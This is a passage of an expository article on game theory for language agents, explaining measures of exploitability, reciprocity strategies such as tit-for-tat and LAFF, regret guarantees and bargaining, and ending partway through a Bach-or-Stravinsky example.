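# The trade-off between low exploitability and cooperativeness in language agents

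## Games with partly shared interests, and what it means to exploit an agent

A language agent is a system built on a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) that takes actions or negotiates, often through free-form messages. It usually works for a person or firm, which economists call its principal. When it deals with another agent or a human, the two sides usually share some interests and conflict on others. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both may prefer a deal at some price to no deal.

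Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe the typical situation, in which two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them and then release those systems without coordinating. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) considers a firm that must decide whether to hand a class of procurement contracts to an autonomous agent. It measures whether the deal closes, how many rounds it takes, and how much of the surplus (the value the deal creates for both sides together) the parties realise, with and without a charge for delay.

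An agent can fail its principal by being too easy to take advantage of, or by being so guarded that it loses deals that would have served both sides. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that negotiators built on language models accept unfavourable offers and remain open to adversarial persuasion. Designers can respond by hardening an agent, which means making any change, through training, prompting or rules, that is intended to make it less exploitable. But hardening may also make the agent too guarded. Judging whether it does requires a definition of "exploitable", a word that has at least four meanings in games with partly shared interests.

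### The prisoner's dilemma

In a mixed-motive game, the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. One type is the social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) describes a case in which programs gathering training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting sites, and their combined traffic took some of the sites down. Another type is the bargaining problem, in which several good agreements are available and the parties disagree about which to choose.

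The standard social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Piche and colleagues use, the game looks like this (the agent's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the strategy that earns it the most against a given strategy of the other player. Here defection is the best response to every strategy, because it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

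The security value, or maximin value, is the highest payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the other player does. A player who defects gets at least 1, but a player who cooperates with probability *p* gets an expected payoff of 1 − *p* if the other player defects, which is less than 1 for any positive *p*. The security value is therefore 1, and only a player who defects with certainty can guarantee it.

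All of this concerns the one-shot game, which is played only once. If the players meet repeatedly, a player can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection (reciprocity), and the set of equilibria changes.

### The clean case: zero-sum games

Exploitability comes from the study of games such as poker and chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, where the loser gives the winner 1 point, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent. No strategy guarantees a higher average, so 0 is the value of the game. A player who always throws rock loses 1 point a round to an opponent who always throws paper, and so falls 1 point short of the value.

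Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall as

δ = *v*\* − *v*(π, *b*(π)),

where *v*\* is the value of the game to the player, π is the player's strategy, *b*(π) is the opponent's best response to it, and *v*(π, *b*(π)) is what the player then earns. Adding the shortfalls of both players gives a number known as NashConv, and exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players.

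This works so well because several ways of measuring a strategy's weakness agree in a two-player zero-sum game. The reply that earns the opponent the most also hurts the player the most, and the opponent's gain above the value of the game equals the player's loss below it. The total that both players could gain by deviating from their present strategies equals the sum of their losses below the value when each faces a best reply. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for learning in games, gives this guarantee as the reason equilibrium play is commonly considered optimal in these games.

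Exploitability measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They therefore propose training an opponent against a frozen copy of the agent and measuring both how much the opponent wins and how much training it needs.

Ordinary matches can also understate how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc poker, a small poker game that researchers use for testing, one trained agent lost an average of 0.72 points a game to a program that plays close to equilibrium. Its NashConv, computed with exact best responses, was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of an agent that moved at random. NashConv adds up both seats, so the per-seat figure is 2.39, more than three times the loss in the matches. A modest loss to one capable opponent is therefore only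 a lower bound on what a dedicated one could win, and the same is true for language agents.

### Four meanings in mixed-motive games

When payoffs don't add up to a constant, those equalities no longer hold. An opponent that maximizes its own payoff need not choose the reply that hurts the agent most. There may also be several equilibria worth different amounts to each player, in which case the game has no single value against which to measure an agent's losses. Piche and colleagues tested their agents against greedy opponents and opponents that learn, because a worst-case guarantee "is not straightforward to define in general-sum games". Researchers still use the word exploitability, but for different quantities.

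*Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) defines exploitability as a distance from equilibrium: the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by changing its own strategy alone. The sum is zero exactly at equilibrium, in mixed-motive games as in zero-sum ones. Because it describes a combination of strategies, scoring a single agent requires choosing a partner, and a copy of the agent is the natural choice. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which switching to defection gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Two agents that always defect score 0, and two that always cooperate score 4. A cooperator paired with a defector scores only 1, since only the cooperator could gain by switching. Exploitability is therefore four times as high for two agents that cooperate successfully as for an exploiter and its victim.

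A different measure is the shortfall from the security value, which is how far an agent's payoff can fall below the amount it could have guaranteed itself. The shortfall is 0 for "always defect", which never earns less than 1, and 1 for "always cooperate", which can earn 0. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) compares the payoffs that learning algorithms actually earned with the same benchmark, and calls the difference maxmin distance. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did best of the algorithms compared on this measure, but it still ended below its security value in 1.8% of runs. The next best did so in 7.4%.

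The third option is to measure how much the opponent earns above a fair share. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) define the fair outcome as the enforceable one that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. Roughly, they call an agent non-exploitable if an opponent who insists on an unfair bargain cannot average more than its fair share in the long run. A defector earns 5 against "always cooperate", which is 2 above its fair share, while an opponent facing "always defect" can earn at most 1, which is 2 below.

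This benchmark needs a prior view of what is fair, and players may disagree about that. In a symmetric game an equal share is the obvious candidate, but an agent cannot always secure even that. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) proves that, in symmetric games with many players, this is impossible against opponents who can change their strategies arbitrarily fast.

The last measure of exploitation is the payoff gap between exploiter and victim, which many experiments on language models report. Piche and colleagues trained one model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The learner's reward rose, the frozen model's fell, and the gap widened, which they took as a sign of exploitation. In the one-shot dilemma, "always cooperate" can end up 5 points behind its opponent, while "always defect" can never end up behind.

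| Quantity in the one-shot dilemma | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from equilibrium (against a copy) | 0 | 4 |
| Largest shortfall from the security value of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent's largest profit above a fair share of 3 | none | 2 |
| Largest payoff gap in the opponent's favour | 0 | 5 |

So "always defect" gets a perfect score on all of these measures. Yet two agents that always defect earn 1 point each per round when they could have earned 3. Distance from equilibrium and shortfall from the security value don't reflect that loss. The fair-share calculation does if its negative sign is kept, because the partner of an agent that always defects ends up 2 points below its fair share. The payoff gap shows a loss only when the partner cooperates, and then the agent that always defects is the exploiter, 5 points ahead.

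In the prisoner's dilemma, the four quantities rank the two agents the same way, but in other games they can disagree. DiGiovanni and Tewari's leading example is the game of Chicken, in which each player can yield or insist. If both yield, each gets 0.5. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. If both insist, both get 0. The security value is 0.25, because a player can guarantee that much by yielding. If one player commits to always insisting, a learner that always finds its best response will learn to yield. The pair is then at a Nash equilibrium, so the distance from equilibrium is 0. The learner gets exactly its security value, so its shortfall is also 0. But if the players had taken turns insisting, each would have averaged 0.625. The insisting player's profit above that fair share is 0.375 a round, and the payoff gap is 0.75.

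Resisting the bully also hurts the learner. If the learner keeps to the turn-taking and insists in every other round, the bully averages only 0.5, less than its fair share, and so has a reason to stop. Until the bully stops, the learner averages 0.125, which is below its security value. An agent designed to avoid falling below its security value will therefore give in, while one designed to resist unfair bargains will accept a loss to enforce a fair one. Two teams could both report making an agent less exploitable after pushing its behavior in opposite directions.

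A finding that a model is exploitable therefore means little unless we know the benchmark. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tests language models in auctions, markets and public goods games, and compares the outcomes with equilibrium predictions and with play against rational and adversarial opponents. It finds that the models depart systematically from equilibrium, concede too much, and give way under anchoring (the pull of a first figure on later offers) and strategic pressure. The comparison with adversarial opponents bears directly on whether someone could take advantage of such a model. The comparison with equilibrium is harder to interpret. In the textbook public goods game, where players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, the equilibrium is to pay nothing, so a model that contributes departs from equilibrium even when the whole group ends up richer.

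### Measuring cooperation

The simplest measure of cooperation is joint welfare, which combines all parties' payoffs. By default it is their sum, though other formulas exist and can recommend different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sum is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects on the other, and 2 when both defect. Mutual defection lowers the sum by 4 points, but exploitation lowers it by only 1, even though one party takes everything. Joint welfare therefore cannot stand in for a measure of exploitation.

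An agent's results can also differ greatly depending on its partner. In self-play it plays copies of itself, and in cross-play it plays independently built partners, as the systems of Stastny and colleagues' two companies would. Suppose two developers each train a driving agent alongside its own copies, and one agent learns to keep left while the other learns to keep right. Each does perfectly in self-play, but the two collide when they first meet. Since agents that serve different principals will mostly meet independently built agents, good results in self-play are weak evidence of how well they will do.

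One would instead want cooperative robustness, which is how reliably an agent reaches mutually beneficial outcomes with unfamiliar partners who do not seek to exploit it, including partners with different ideas of fairness. Low exploitability concerns the worst opponent an agent could meet. The two goals conflict because the agent often cannot tell, at least at first, which kind of player it is facing.

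### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that hardening reduces cooperation can mean either that every possible method must do so or only that current methods do. The second reading leaves open whether better methods could avoid the loss.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the simplest place to test the stronger claim. Without information about its partner, an agent can choose only the probability *p* with which it cooperates. Its worst-case payoff is 1 − *p*, and its payoff against a copy of itself is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises from 1 at *p* = 0 to 3 at *p* = 1. Raising *p* increases the payoff against a copy but lowers the worst-case payoff, so the trade-off is unavoidable if exploitability means shortfall from the security value. Part of the trade-off disappears if exploitability instead means the opponent's profit above a fair share, which is 3 here. A defector earns 1 +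 4*p* against this agent, which is at most 3 when *p* is at most one half. At *p* = 1/2, the agent earns 2.25 against a copy, compared with 1 for mutual defection, and no opponent earns more than the fair share.

It is harder to tell whether avoiding exploitation still means giving up some cooperation when agents meet repeatedly, talk, or know something about each other. Stastny and colleagues argue that bargaining problems involve a fundamental trade-off between exploitability and cooperative robustness, because an agent flexible enough to accept several ideas of fairness will end up following a partner who accepts only one. DiGiovanni and Tewari's definition also includes a setting that trades exploitability against flexibility towards different opponents. But they prove that a single algorithm can be non-exploitable in their sense and still do well against several broad classes of opponent,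 which suggests that how much an agent must give up depends on which partners it is meant to do well with.

The evidence for the weaker claim, which is about what developers and their training methods produce, is experimental. Piche and colleagues find that naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains each agent on its own reward as if the others were part of a fixed environment, drove models from several families to greedy play in all three of their test games. In *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues report that recent models consistently defect in single-shot social dilemmas, and cite other work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperate less.

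Neither result is a direct test of hardening. Naive training optimizes for reward, and an agent that defects because defection earns more reward may be hard to exploit only as a by-product. A direct test would harden an agent on purpose, state the benchmark, and measure how the agent deals with well-meaning strangers before and after. Different evidence would also refute each of the two claims. One agent shown to be both safe and cooperative in a given class of games would disprove the claim that hardening must reduce cooperation there. It would not disprove the claim about current practice, since developers may not be building such agents.

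## How far reciprocity protects an agent in repeated games

In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent can do better against a copy of itself only by accepting a lower worst-case payoff. Repetition weakens this trade-off because the agent can base its next move on its partner's last one. The simplest such rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Researchers have trained language models towards this rule.

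### What tit-for-tat costs and what it earns

Suppose the game lasts *N* rounds and has the same payoffs as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator when they meet). Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round against a partner that always defects. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns 3 every round.

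| Total over *N* rounds | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 3*N* | *N* − 1 |
| **Agent always defects** | *N* + 4 | *N* |

Suppose that a share *x* of the agent's partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat then earns more on average than constant defection if

3*Nx* + (*N* − 1)(1 − *x*) > (*N* + 4)*x* + *N*(1 − *x*),

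which simplifies to *x* > 1/(2*N* − 3) when *N* is at least 2. For ten rounds the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%, and for a hundred rounds it is about 0.5%. For three rounds it is a third, and over two rounds tit-for-tat can at best draw level. In a single round there is no earlier move to copy, and constant defection wins whatever the partners do.

Tit-for-tat also does well on the four measures of exploitability. Over a whole match it can fall at most 1 point below its security value. The most profitable reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns the opponent 2 points more than its fair share. The payoff gap never exceeds 5, because an opponent that has defected on tit-for-tat once must take the loser's payoff itself before it can do so again. Two copies could each gain 2 by changing strategy, so their distance from equilibrium is 4. "Always cooperate" has the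 same four figures in a single round, but it can lose that much every round. Tit-for-tat can lose it only once per match, so its loss per round shrinks towards 0 as the match gets longer.

This protection depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, each has a reason to defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) cites the general result that when a one-shot game has a single Nash equilibrium, the only subgame perfect equilibrium of its finitely repeated version is to play that equilibrium every round. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if every player's plan stays optimal after any history of play.

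Suppose instead that the game continues after each round with probability *w*. The most tempting deviation against tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5/(1 − *w*²) in expectation, while steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when *w* is 2/3 or more, so that the expected match lasts at least three rounds. An agent that meets each counterparty once, with no reputation carried over, gets nothing from reciprocity.

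### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat retaliates against accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. Suppose two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move, perhaps because they misread the history. If one defects by mistake while both are cooperating, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns to exploit each other, for an average payoff of 2.5 each per round. This continues until one of them makes another mistake, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Mutual defection also lasts until one of them makes a mistake.

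In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in feuds and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25, the same as if both agents chose every move by coin toss. This holds however rare the errors are, as long as the match is long enough. If each player errs on 1% of its moves, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and a ten-round match has no errors about 82% of the time. Noise is therefore mainly a problem in long matches, where reciprocity otherwise works best.

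The usual remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *g*. Per Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) calculates how much a player can safely forgive. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992) simulates evolving populations and finds that strict tit-for-tat can eliminate defectors but is then replaced by generous tit-for-tat.

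Between two generous players, a feud has a chance *g* of ending each round, so it lasts 1/*g* rounds on average and lowers the pair's combined score by 1 point per round. With *g* = 1/3 and a 1% error rate, each player averages about 2.97 points a round. But forgiveness lets a constant defector exploit the agent, which earns 1 − *g* a round while the defector earns 1 + 4*g*.

A selfish opponent earns more from constant defection than the 3 points per round available from cooperation only if *g* is above 1/2. A more careful exploiter defects once and then returns to cooperation. It immediately gains 2 points, earning 5 rather than 3. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the exploiter then loses 3 points, for an expected loss of 3(1 − *g*). This loss is at least 2 as long as *g* is no more than 1/3, so up to that level no pattern of defection beats steady cooperation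 in the long run.

| Probability of forgiving | Agent's payoff against a constant defector | Constant defector's payoff | Payoff from alternating defection and cooperation | Average length of a feud between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | until the next slip |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 rounds |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.25 | 2 rounds |

Raising *g* from 0 to 1/3 therefore makes the agent more exploitable by one benchmark but not by another. Its long-run shortfall from the security value rises from 0 to a third of a point per round, while the most an opponent can earn stays at the fair share of 3. Which benchmark matters depends on the opponents. A self-interested opponent has no reason to defect on an agent with *g* = 1/3, since a constant defector earns 0.67 a round less than the fair share and leaves the agent 0.33 below its security value. But a hostile or badly built opponent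 may defect anyway.

In a long match, generous players with *g* = 1/3 earn more than constant defectors only if at least a third of their partners are also generous. For strict tit-for-tat, this threshold falls towards zero as the match gets longer. One forgiving player is enough to end a cycle of retaliation, although it takes about twice as long as when both forgive, so each developer would rather the other side's agent did the forgiving.

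### What to ask of an agent that learns

Tit-for-tat is a fixed rule for one game. An agent that must work out how its partner behaves needs a broader standard, and Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three requirements:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent from a class that the designer chooses, the agent's average payoff comes close to that of a best response.
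- Safety: against any opponent at all, the average comes close to the security value or exceeds it.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the agent earns close to what it would get in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

The agent must meet these requirements with high probability, after a number of rounds that does not grow too fast with the size of the game and the precision required.

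Powers and Shoham were replacing an older standard that compares the learner with the best response to the moves its opponent actually made. Researchers now usually express it through external regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same opposing moves. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds earns 300 points. Defecting against those 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the agent's regret is 200. But tit-for-tat would have defected in response, so an agent that always defected would really have earned 104. Powers and Shoham point out that a learner that meets the older standard must defect against tit-for-tat in every round and lose the gains from cooperation.

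Their own criteria avoid this only if the designer chooses the target class well. The algorithm they prove correct targets stationary opponents, which draw every move from the same distribution regardless of history. This excludes tit-for-tat. The algorithm starts by committing to the strategy that does best against an opponent who best-responds. If that fails, it plays a best response to what it has seen, and it switches to the maximin strategy when its average drops too low. In the prisoner's dilemma all three strategies are to defect, so two copies average about 1 each. This still satisfies compatibility because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, so an agent can meet all three criteria and be no more cooperative than "always defect".

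Even a target class of two partners can be too large for an agent to guarantee itself the best long-run payoff against each. In an example that DiGiovanni and Tewari credit to Powers and Shoham, one possible partner always cooperates, and the other plays grim trigger, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects for good. The best response to the first is to always defect, which earns 5 a round, and the best response to the second is to always cooperate, which earns 3. Both partners behave identically until the agent defects, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting, and against grim trigger this reduces its long-run average to 1.

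An agent that never defects falls 2 points a round short of the best response to the cooperator, and one that defects even once falls equally short against the punisher. Randomizing between the two plans cannot bring the larger of the two expected shortfalls below 1. The example rules out getting the most out of every partner, but an agent that accepts 3 points a round can get it from both by always cooperating. The example is more worrying for a hardened agent that opens with a defection to be safe, because against the punisher it loses every later gain from cooperation.

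*Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) extended the criteria to opponents that adapt to recent play. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* describes the algorithm of Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) as the only one then known to meet all three against such opponents in arbitrary repeated games.

Safety in this sense doesn't prevent a partner from taking an unfair share. In Powers and Shoham's tournament across a large collection of games, their algorithm earned more than its rivals did against every opponent except a copy of itself. But it always yielded to a strategy that committed to the outcome best for itself, so it got the worse outcome in games like Chicken. Yielding satisfies both safety and targeted optimality, since it guarantees the security value and is the best response to an opponent that will never yield.

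### An algorithm that refuses unfair bargains

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm called LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) to close this gap. It uses both players' payoffs and the opponent's recent moves, and the players can coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that decides whose turn it is. In Chicken, taking turns in this way gives each player its fair value of 0.625, compared with a security value of 0.25.

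LAFF switches between four sub-algorithms, which the paper calls experts:

- The Conditional Follower learns a best response by Q-learning, on the assumption that the opponent behaves consistently.
- The Bully Leader commits to the enforceable outcome that is best for LAFF and punishes deviations from it.
- The Egalitarian Leader does the same for the fair outcome, with the mildest punishment that makes deviating unprofitable.
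- The Conditional Maximin plays the strategy that guarantees the security value.

LAFF starts with its most ambitious target, the payoff of the enforceable outcome that is best for itself. It tries the Follower and then the Bully Leader with this target. If both fall short, it tries the Follower again and then the Egalitarian Leader, with the fair value as the target. If these also fall short, it tries the Follower with the security value as the target, and if that fails it settles on Maximin. At each stage it moves on only when its average payoff has fallen below the target by more than chance and learning time can explain.

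Two of these experts could reward a bully, so each includes a test for exploitation. The Follower checks at regular intervals whether its average payoff is below a fairness threshold *V*, after allowing for payoff lost while learning. If so, it stops adapting and plays the Egalitarian Leader's strategy. Maximin checks the opponent's payoff and switches to the same strategy for the rest of the game if the opponent is earning about its fair share or more.

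For example, when LAFF plays Chicken against a player that always insists, its Follower learns to yield and earns 0.25. Because this is below the target of 0.625, LAFF switches to fair play, in which it insists half of the time. The Bully Leader also insists, so both players get 0. The later stages miss their targets too. Maximin yields, but because the opponent then earns 1, LAFF returns to fair play permanently. The opponent no longer gains from bullying, but LAFF's average stays below its security value, so it fails Powers and Shoham's safety requirement against exactly the opponents it punishes.

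DiGiovanni and Tewari's formal definition covers opponents whose strategy depends only on the last few rounds. Such an opponent is exploitative if the agent's best possible average against it is more than a given margin below *V*, and if it can earn more than its fair share when the agent plays maximin. An algorithm is non-exploitable if no exploitative opponent can average more than its fair share against it in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma, maximin play is to defect, and no opponent can earn more than 1 against it, which is less than its fair share. No opponent is therefore exploitative, and even "always cooperate" counts as non-exploitable. The definition can rule out algorithms in games like Chicken, where maximin play is to give in.

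The threshold *V* trades exploitability against flexibility. In Chicken, for example, a partner might use the shared signal to insist in 70% of rounds and yield in 30%. Accepting this would earn the agent 0.475 and the partner 0.775. With *V* at 0.4, LAFF accepts. With *V* at 0.625, it treats the offer as exploitation and keeps to an even split, so both players insist at the same time in a fifth of the rounds. LAFF then gets 0.425 and the partner 0.575. The refusal makes the unfair offer unprofitable, but if the partner sincerely believes that 70:30 is fair and doesn't change its mind, both sides are worse off for as long as the game lasts.

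The main theorem shows that, with high probability, LAFF's total shortfall from the appropriate benchmark grows no faster than that of Q-learning in an ordinary single-agent problem, roughly as *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. This holds against opponents with bounded memory, opponents that learn a best response to LAFF, and arbitrary adversaries. The benchmark depends on the kind of opponent, and against arbitrary adversaries it is only the security value. The theorem also shows that, with high probability, LAFF is non-exploitable whenever it can enforce a fair outcome.

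The theorem excludes several kinds of opponent. Opponents with bounded memory must let LAFF earn at least *V* and must play every action with positive probability. This excludes grim trigger and strict tit-for-tat, although LAFF did well in simulations against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. Learners must either insist on exactly the fair share or accept any enforceable bargain. The theorem also excludes adversaries that would earn about their fair share or more against maximin play, because a guarantee against them would require LAFF to give in to bullies. DiGiovanni and Tewari add that LAFF sometimes punishes more than it needs to, because it reacts to its own low payoff even when the opponent is also doing badly.

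Their experiments make it possible to quantify the trade-off. They ran a round-robin among eight algorithms over 11 games, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The table averages results over the two seats because some games are asymmetric.

| Algorithm | Payoff against a copy | Payoff against Bully | What Bully earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.785 | 0.655 | 0.88 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 0.775 | 0.575 | 0.715 |
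| LAFF | 0.755 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Among these three, the less an algorithm lets the bully earn, the less it earns itself, both against the bully and against a copy. LAFF earns 0.03 less than Q-learning against a copy, though other differences between the algorithms could account for this. Against the bully, it earns 0.135 less. But LAFF removes the incentive to bully, because a player facing it earns 0.61 by bullying and 0.755 by using LAFF too. Against Q-learning, a player earns more by bullying than by using Q-learning too. Forgiving tit-for-tat also makes bullying unprofitable, but it earned only 0.63 against a Q-learner, which earned 0.795.

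Both users choosing LAFF was an equilibrium, but so was one choosing Bully and the other a Q-learner that gives in. If both chose Bully, each would average only 0.46. In another simulation, where algorithms spread in proportion to their success, LAFF took over the whole population on average.

These results come from matches of 200,000 rounds. Even then, LAFF's shortfall against some of the opponents it should handle kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds in three games. DiGiovanni and Tewari attribute this to the difficulty of tuning LAFF's tests. Two agents negotiating procurement contracts will never meet that often, so LAFF is more useful to them as evidence of what is possible in principle than as a design to copy.

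### Partners that no learner can be sure of

LAFF excludes certain opponents, and Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no algorithm can avoid excluding some, even when the players' interests don't conflict at all. Their learner, Alice, knows the payoffs but not the strategy of her partner, Bob. They compare her long-run average payoff with what she would have averaged by playing the best fixed action against him from the start.

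The first example resembles the grim-trigger problem. Alice has two actions. One version of Bob gives her a payoff of 2 each round as long as she plays the first action, and the other does so as long as she plays the second. If she ever makes the wrong choice, Bob switches permanently to an action that gives her 1. Alice cannot know which Bob she faces before she moves, so the highest average payoff she can guarantee is 3/2 per round.

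Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out such unforgiving partners, which may seem unrealistic. They require Bob to be open-ended. This means that if Alice commits to an action from now on, her long-run average payoff will be the same as if she had played it from the beginning, whatever has happened so far, so she can recover from any mistake. A learner that best-responds to the average of its partner's past moves satisfies this condition in fully cooperative games, so the condition allows ordinary adaptive partners.

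It still isn't enough. Take a game with *N* actions in which a player gets 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm that Alice could use, there is an open-ended Bob against whom her average falls short of the best fixed action by at least

½ [(*N* − 2)/*N* − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With three actions that is about 0.06, with ten it is 0.32, and as *N* grows it approaches 1/2.

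The proof constructs a different partner, Bob, for each kind of learner, Alice. If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so, then matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. If Alice never stops exploring, Bob plays at random each time she tries an action and would start matching her only if she kept at it slightly longer than she is likely to, so she moves on before finding out that he would match her. If Alice might do either, Bob uses whichever approach leaves her worse off.

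Here Bob knows Alice's algorithm and designs his behavior around its weaknesses, which no well-meaning partner would do. Loftin and Oliehoek also note that the strategy Bob needs may not be computable against learners that mix the two approaches, and they leave open whether some algorithm could succeed against every computable partner. They suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts only in ways that make sense given what he believes about Alice. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how often an agent will fail with real partners. It shows, however, that a developer cannot promise cooperation with every willing partner. Caution about exploitation doesn't cause this limit, since no one in the game could exploit the agent.

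### Regret when the opponent reacts

Many guarantees for learning agents are still guarantees of low external regret, a kind of hardening: whatever the opponent does, the agent earns nearly as much as it would have by playing any single action throughout against the same moves. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that a stronger guarantee can leave an agent with a lower payoff. It compares external regret with swap regret, which also measures how much the agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played it. In some games, against an opponent with low swap regret, an agent with only the weaker guarantee never does worse than one with the stronger guarantee and sometimes does better. In almost every game without an equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies, when both players keep swap regret low, at least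 one of them could gain substantially by dropping the guarantee and committing to a fixed strategy.

More encouragingly, Brown and colleagues also show that for any outcome in which neither player has regret, there is a pair of algorithms that reach it together while each keeps its guarantee against arbitrary opponents. Both algorithms follow a shared schedule, count departures from it, and return to ordinary regret-minimizing play after too many. Their designers can choose the no-regret outcome with the highest joint welfare. But separate developers would have to agree on the schedule, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only outcome without external regret is mutual defection.

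Liu and colleagues therefore use a different measure, repeated policy regret, which compares the agent's result with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had responded to it. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, two players who minimize external regret in the repeated prisoner's dilemma end up earning 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat's external regret grows with every round, but it has hardly any repeated policy regret. In the earlier example, the best alternative against tit-for-tat is to defect in the final round, which gains 2 points over the whole match.

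Without restrictions on memory, this measure coincides with the one that Loftin and Oliehoek use, and no algorithm can keep it low in the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove that two restrictions are necessary. The comparison strategy must not change too quickly over time, and neither it nor the opponents may have perfect memory. Limiting the number of rounds they remember isn't enough, because grim trigger needs to look back only one round, where its own latest defection is a record of the earlier offence. Liu and colleagues' stronger condition requires the influence of older moves to fade exponentially.

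The amount of reciprocity this condition allows depends on a parameter γ. One of their efficient algorithms minimizes a simplified version of the new regret, but its proof requires γ to be at most 1/8 in two-player games. At γ = 1/8, an opponent that cooperates with probability 53% after the agent cooperates must still cooperate with probability about 47% after the agent defects. This drop of about 6 percentage points is too small to deter defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where generous tit-for-tat needs a drop of at least 67 points. Their other efficient algorithm allows stronger reciprocity, but it assumes that all players remember a fixed number of rounds, play every action at least occasionally and change their strategies slowly. A generous tit-for-tat player that sometimes errs meets these assumptions.

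A bully can indefinitely exploit even an agent with no repeated policy regret. In Chicken, always yielding to a player who always insists is a best reply, so the agent incurs no regret by yielding. LAFF avoids this only because its designers gave it a fairness threshold, and two well-meaning designers may disagree about where to set that threshold.

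## Bargaining and coordination, where caution can cost agreement

Tit-for-tat works in the prisoner's dilemma partly because both players know what cooperating means. Mutual cooperation is the only obvious joint goal, so an agent can recognize a defection and defect in return. A bargaining problem has several such goals, and each side prefers a different one. An agent that treats every departure from its preferred goal as a defection will punish partners who are trying to cooperate on other terms.

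### Several agreements, several ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues require the competing agreements to be equilibria and to be Pareto-optimal, which means that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about the composer:

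| | Partner picks Bach | Partner picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

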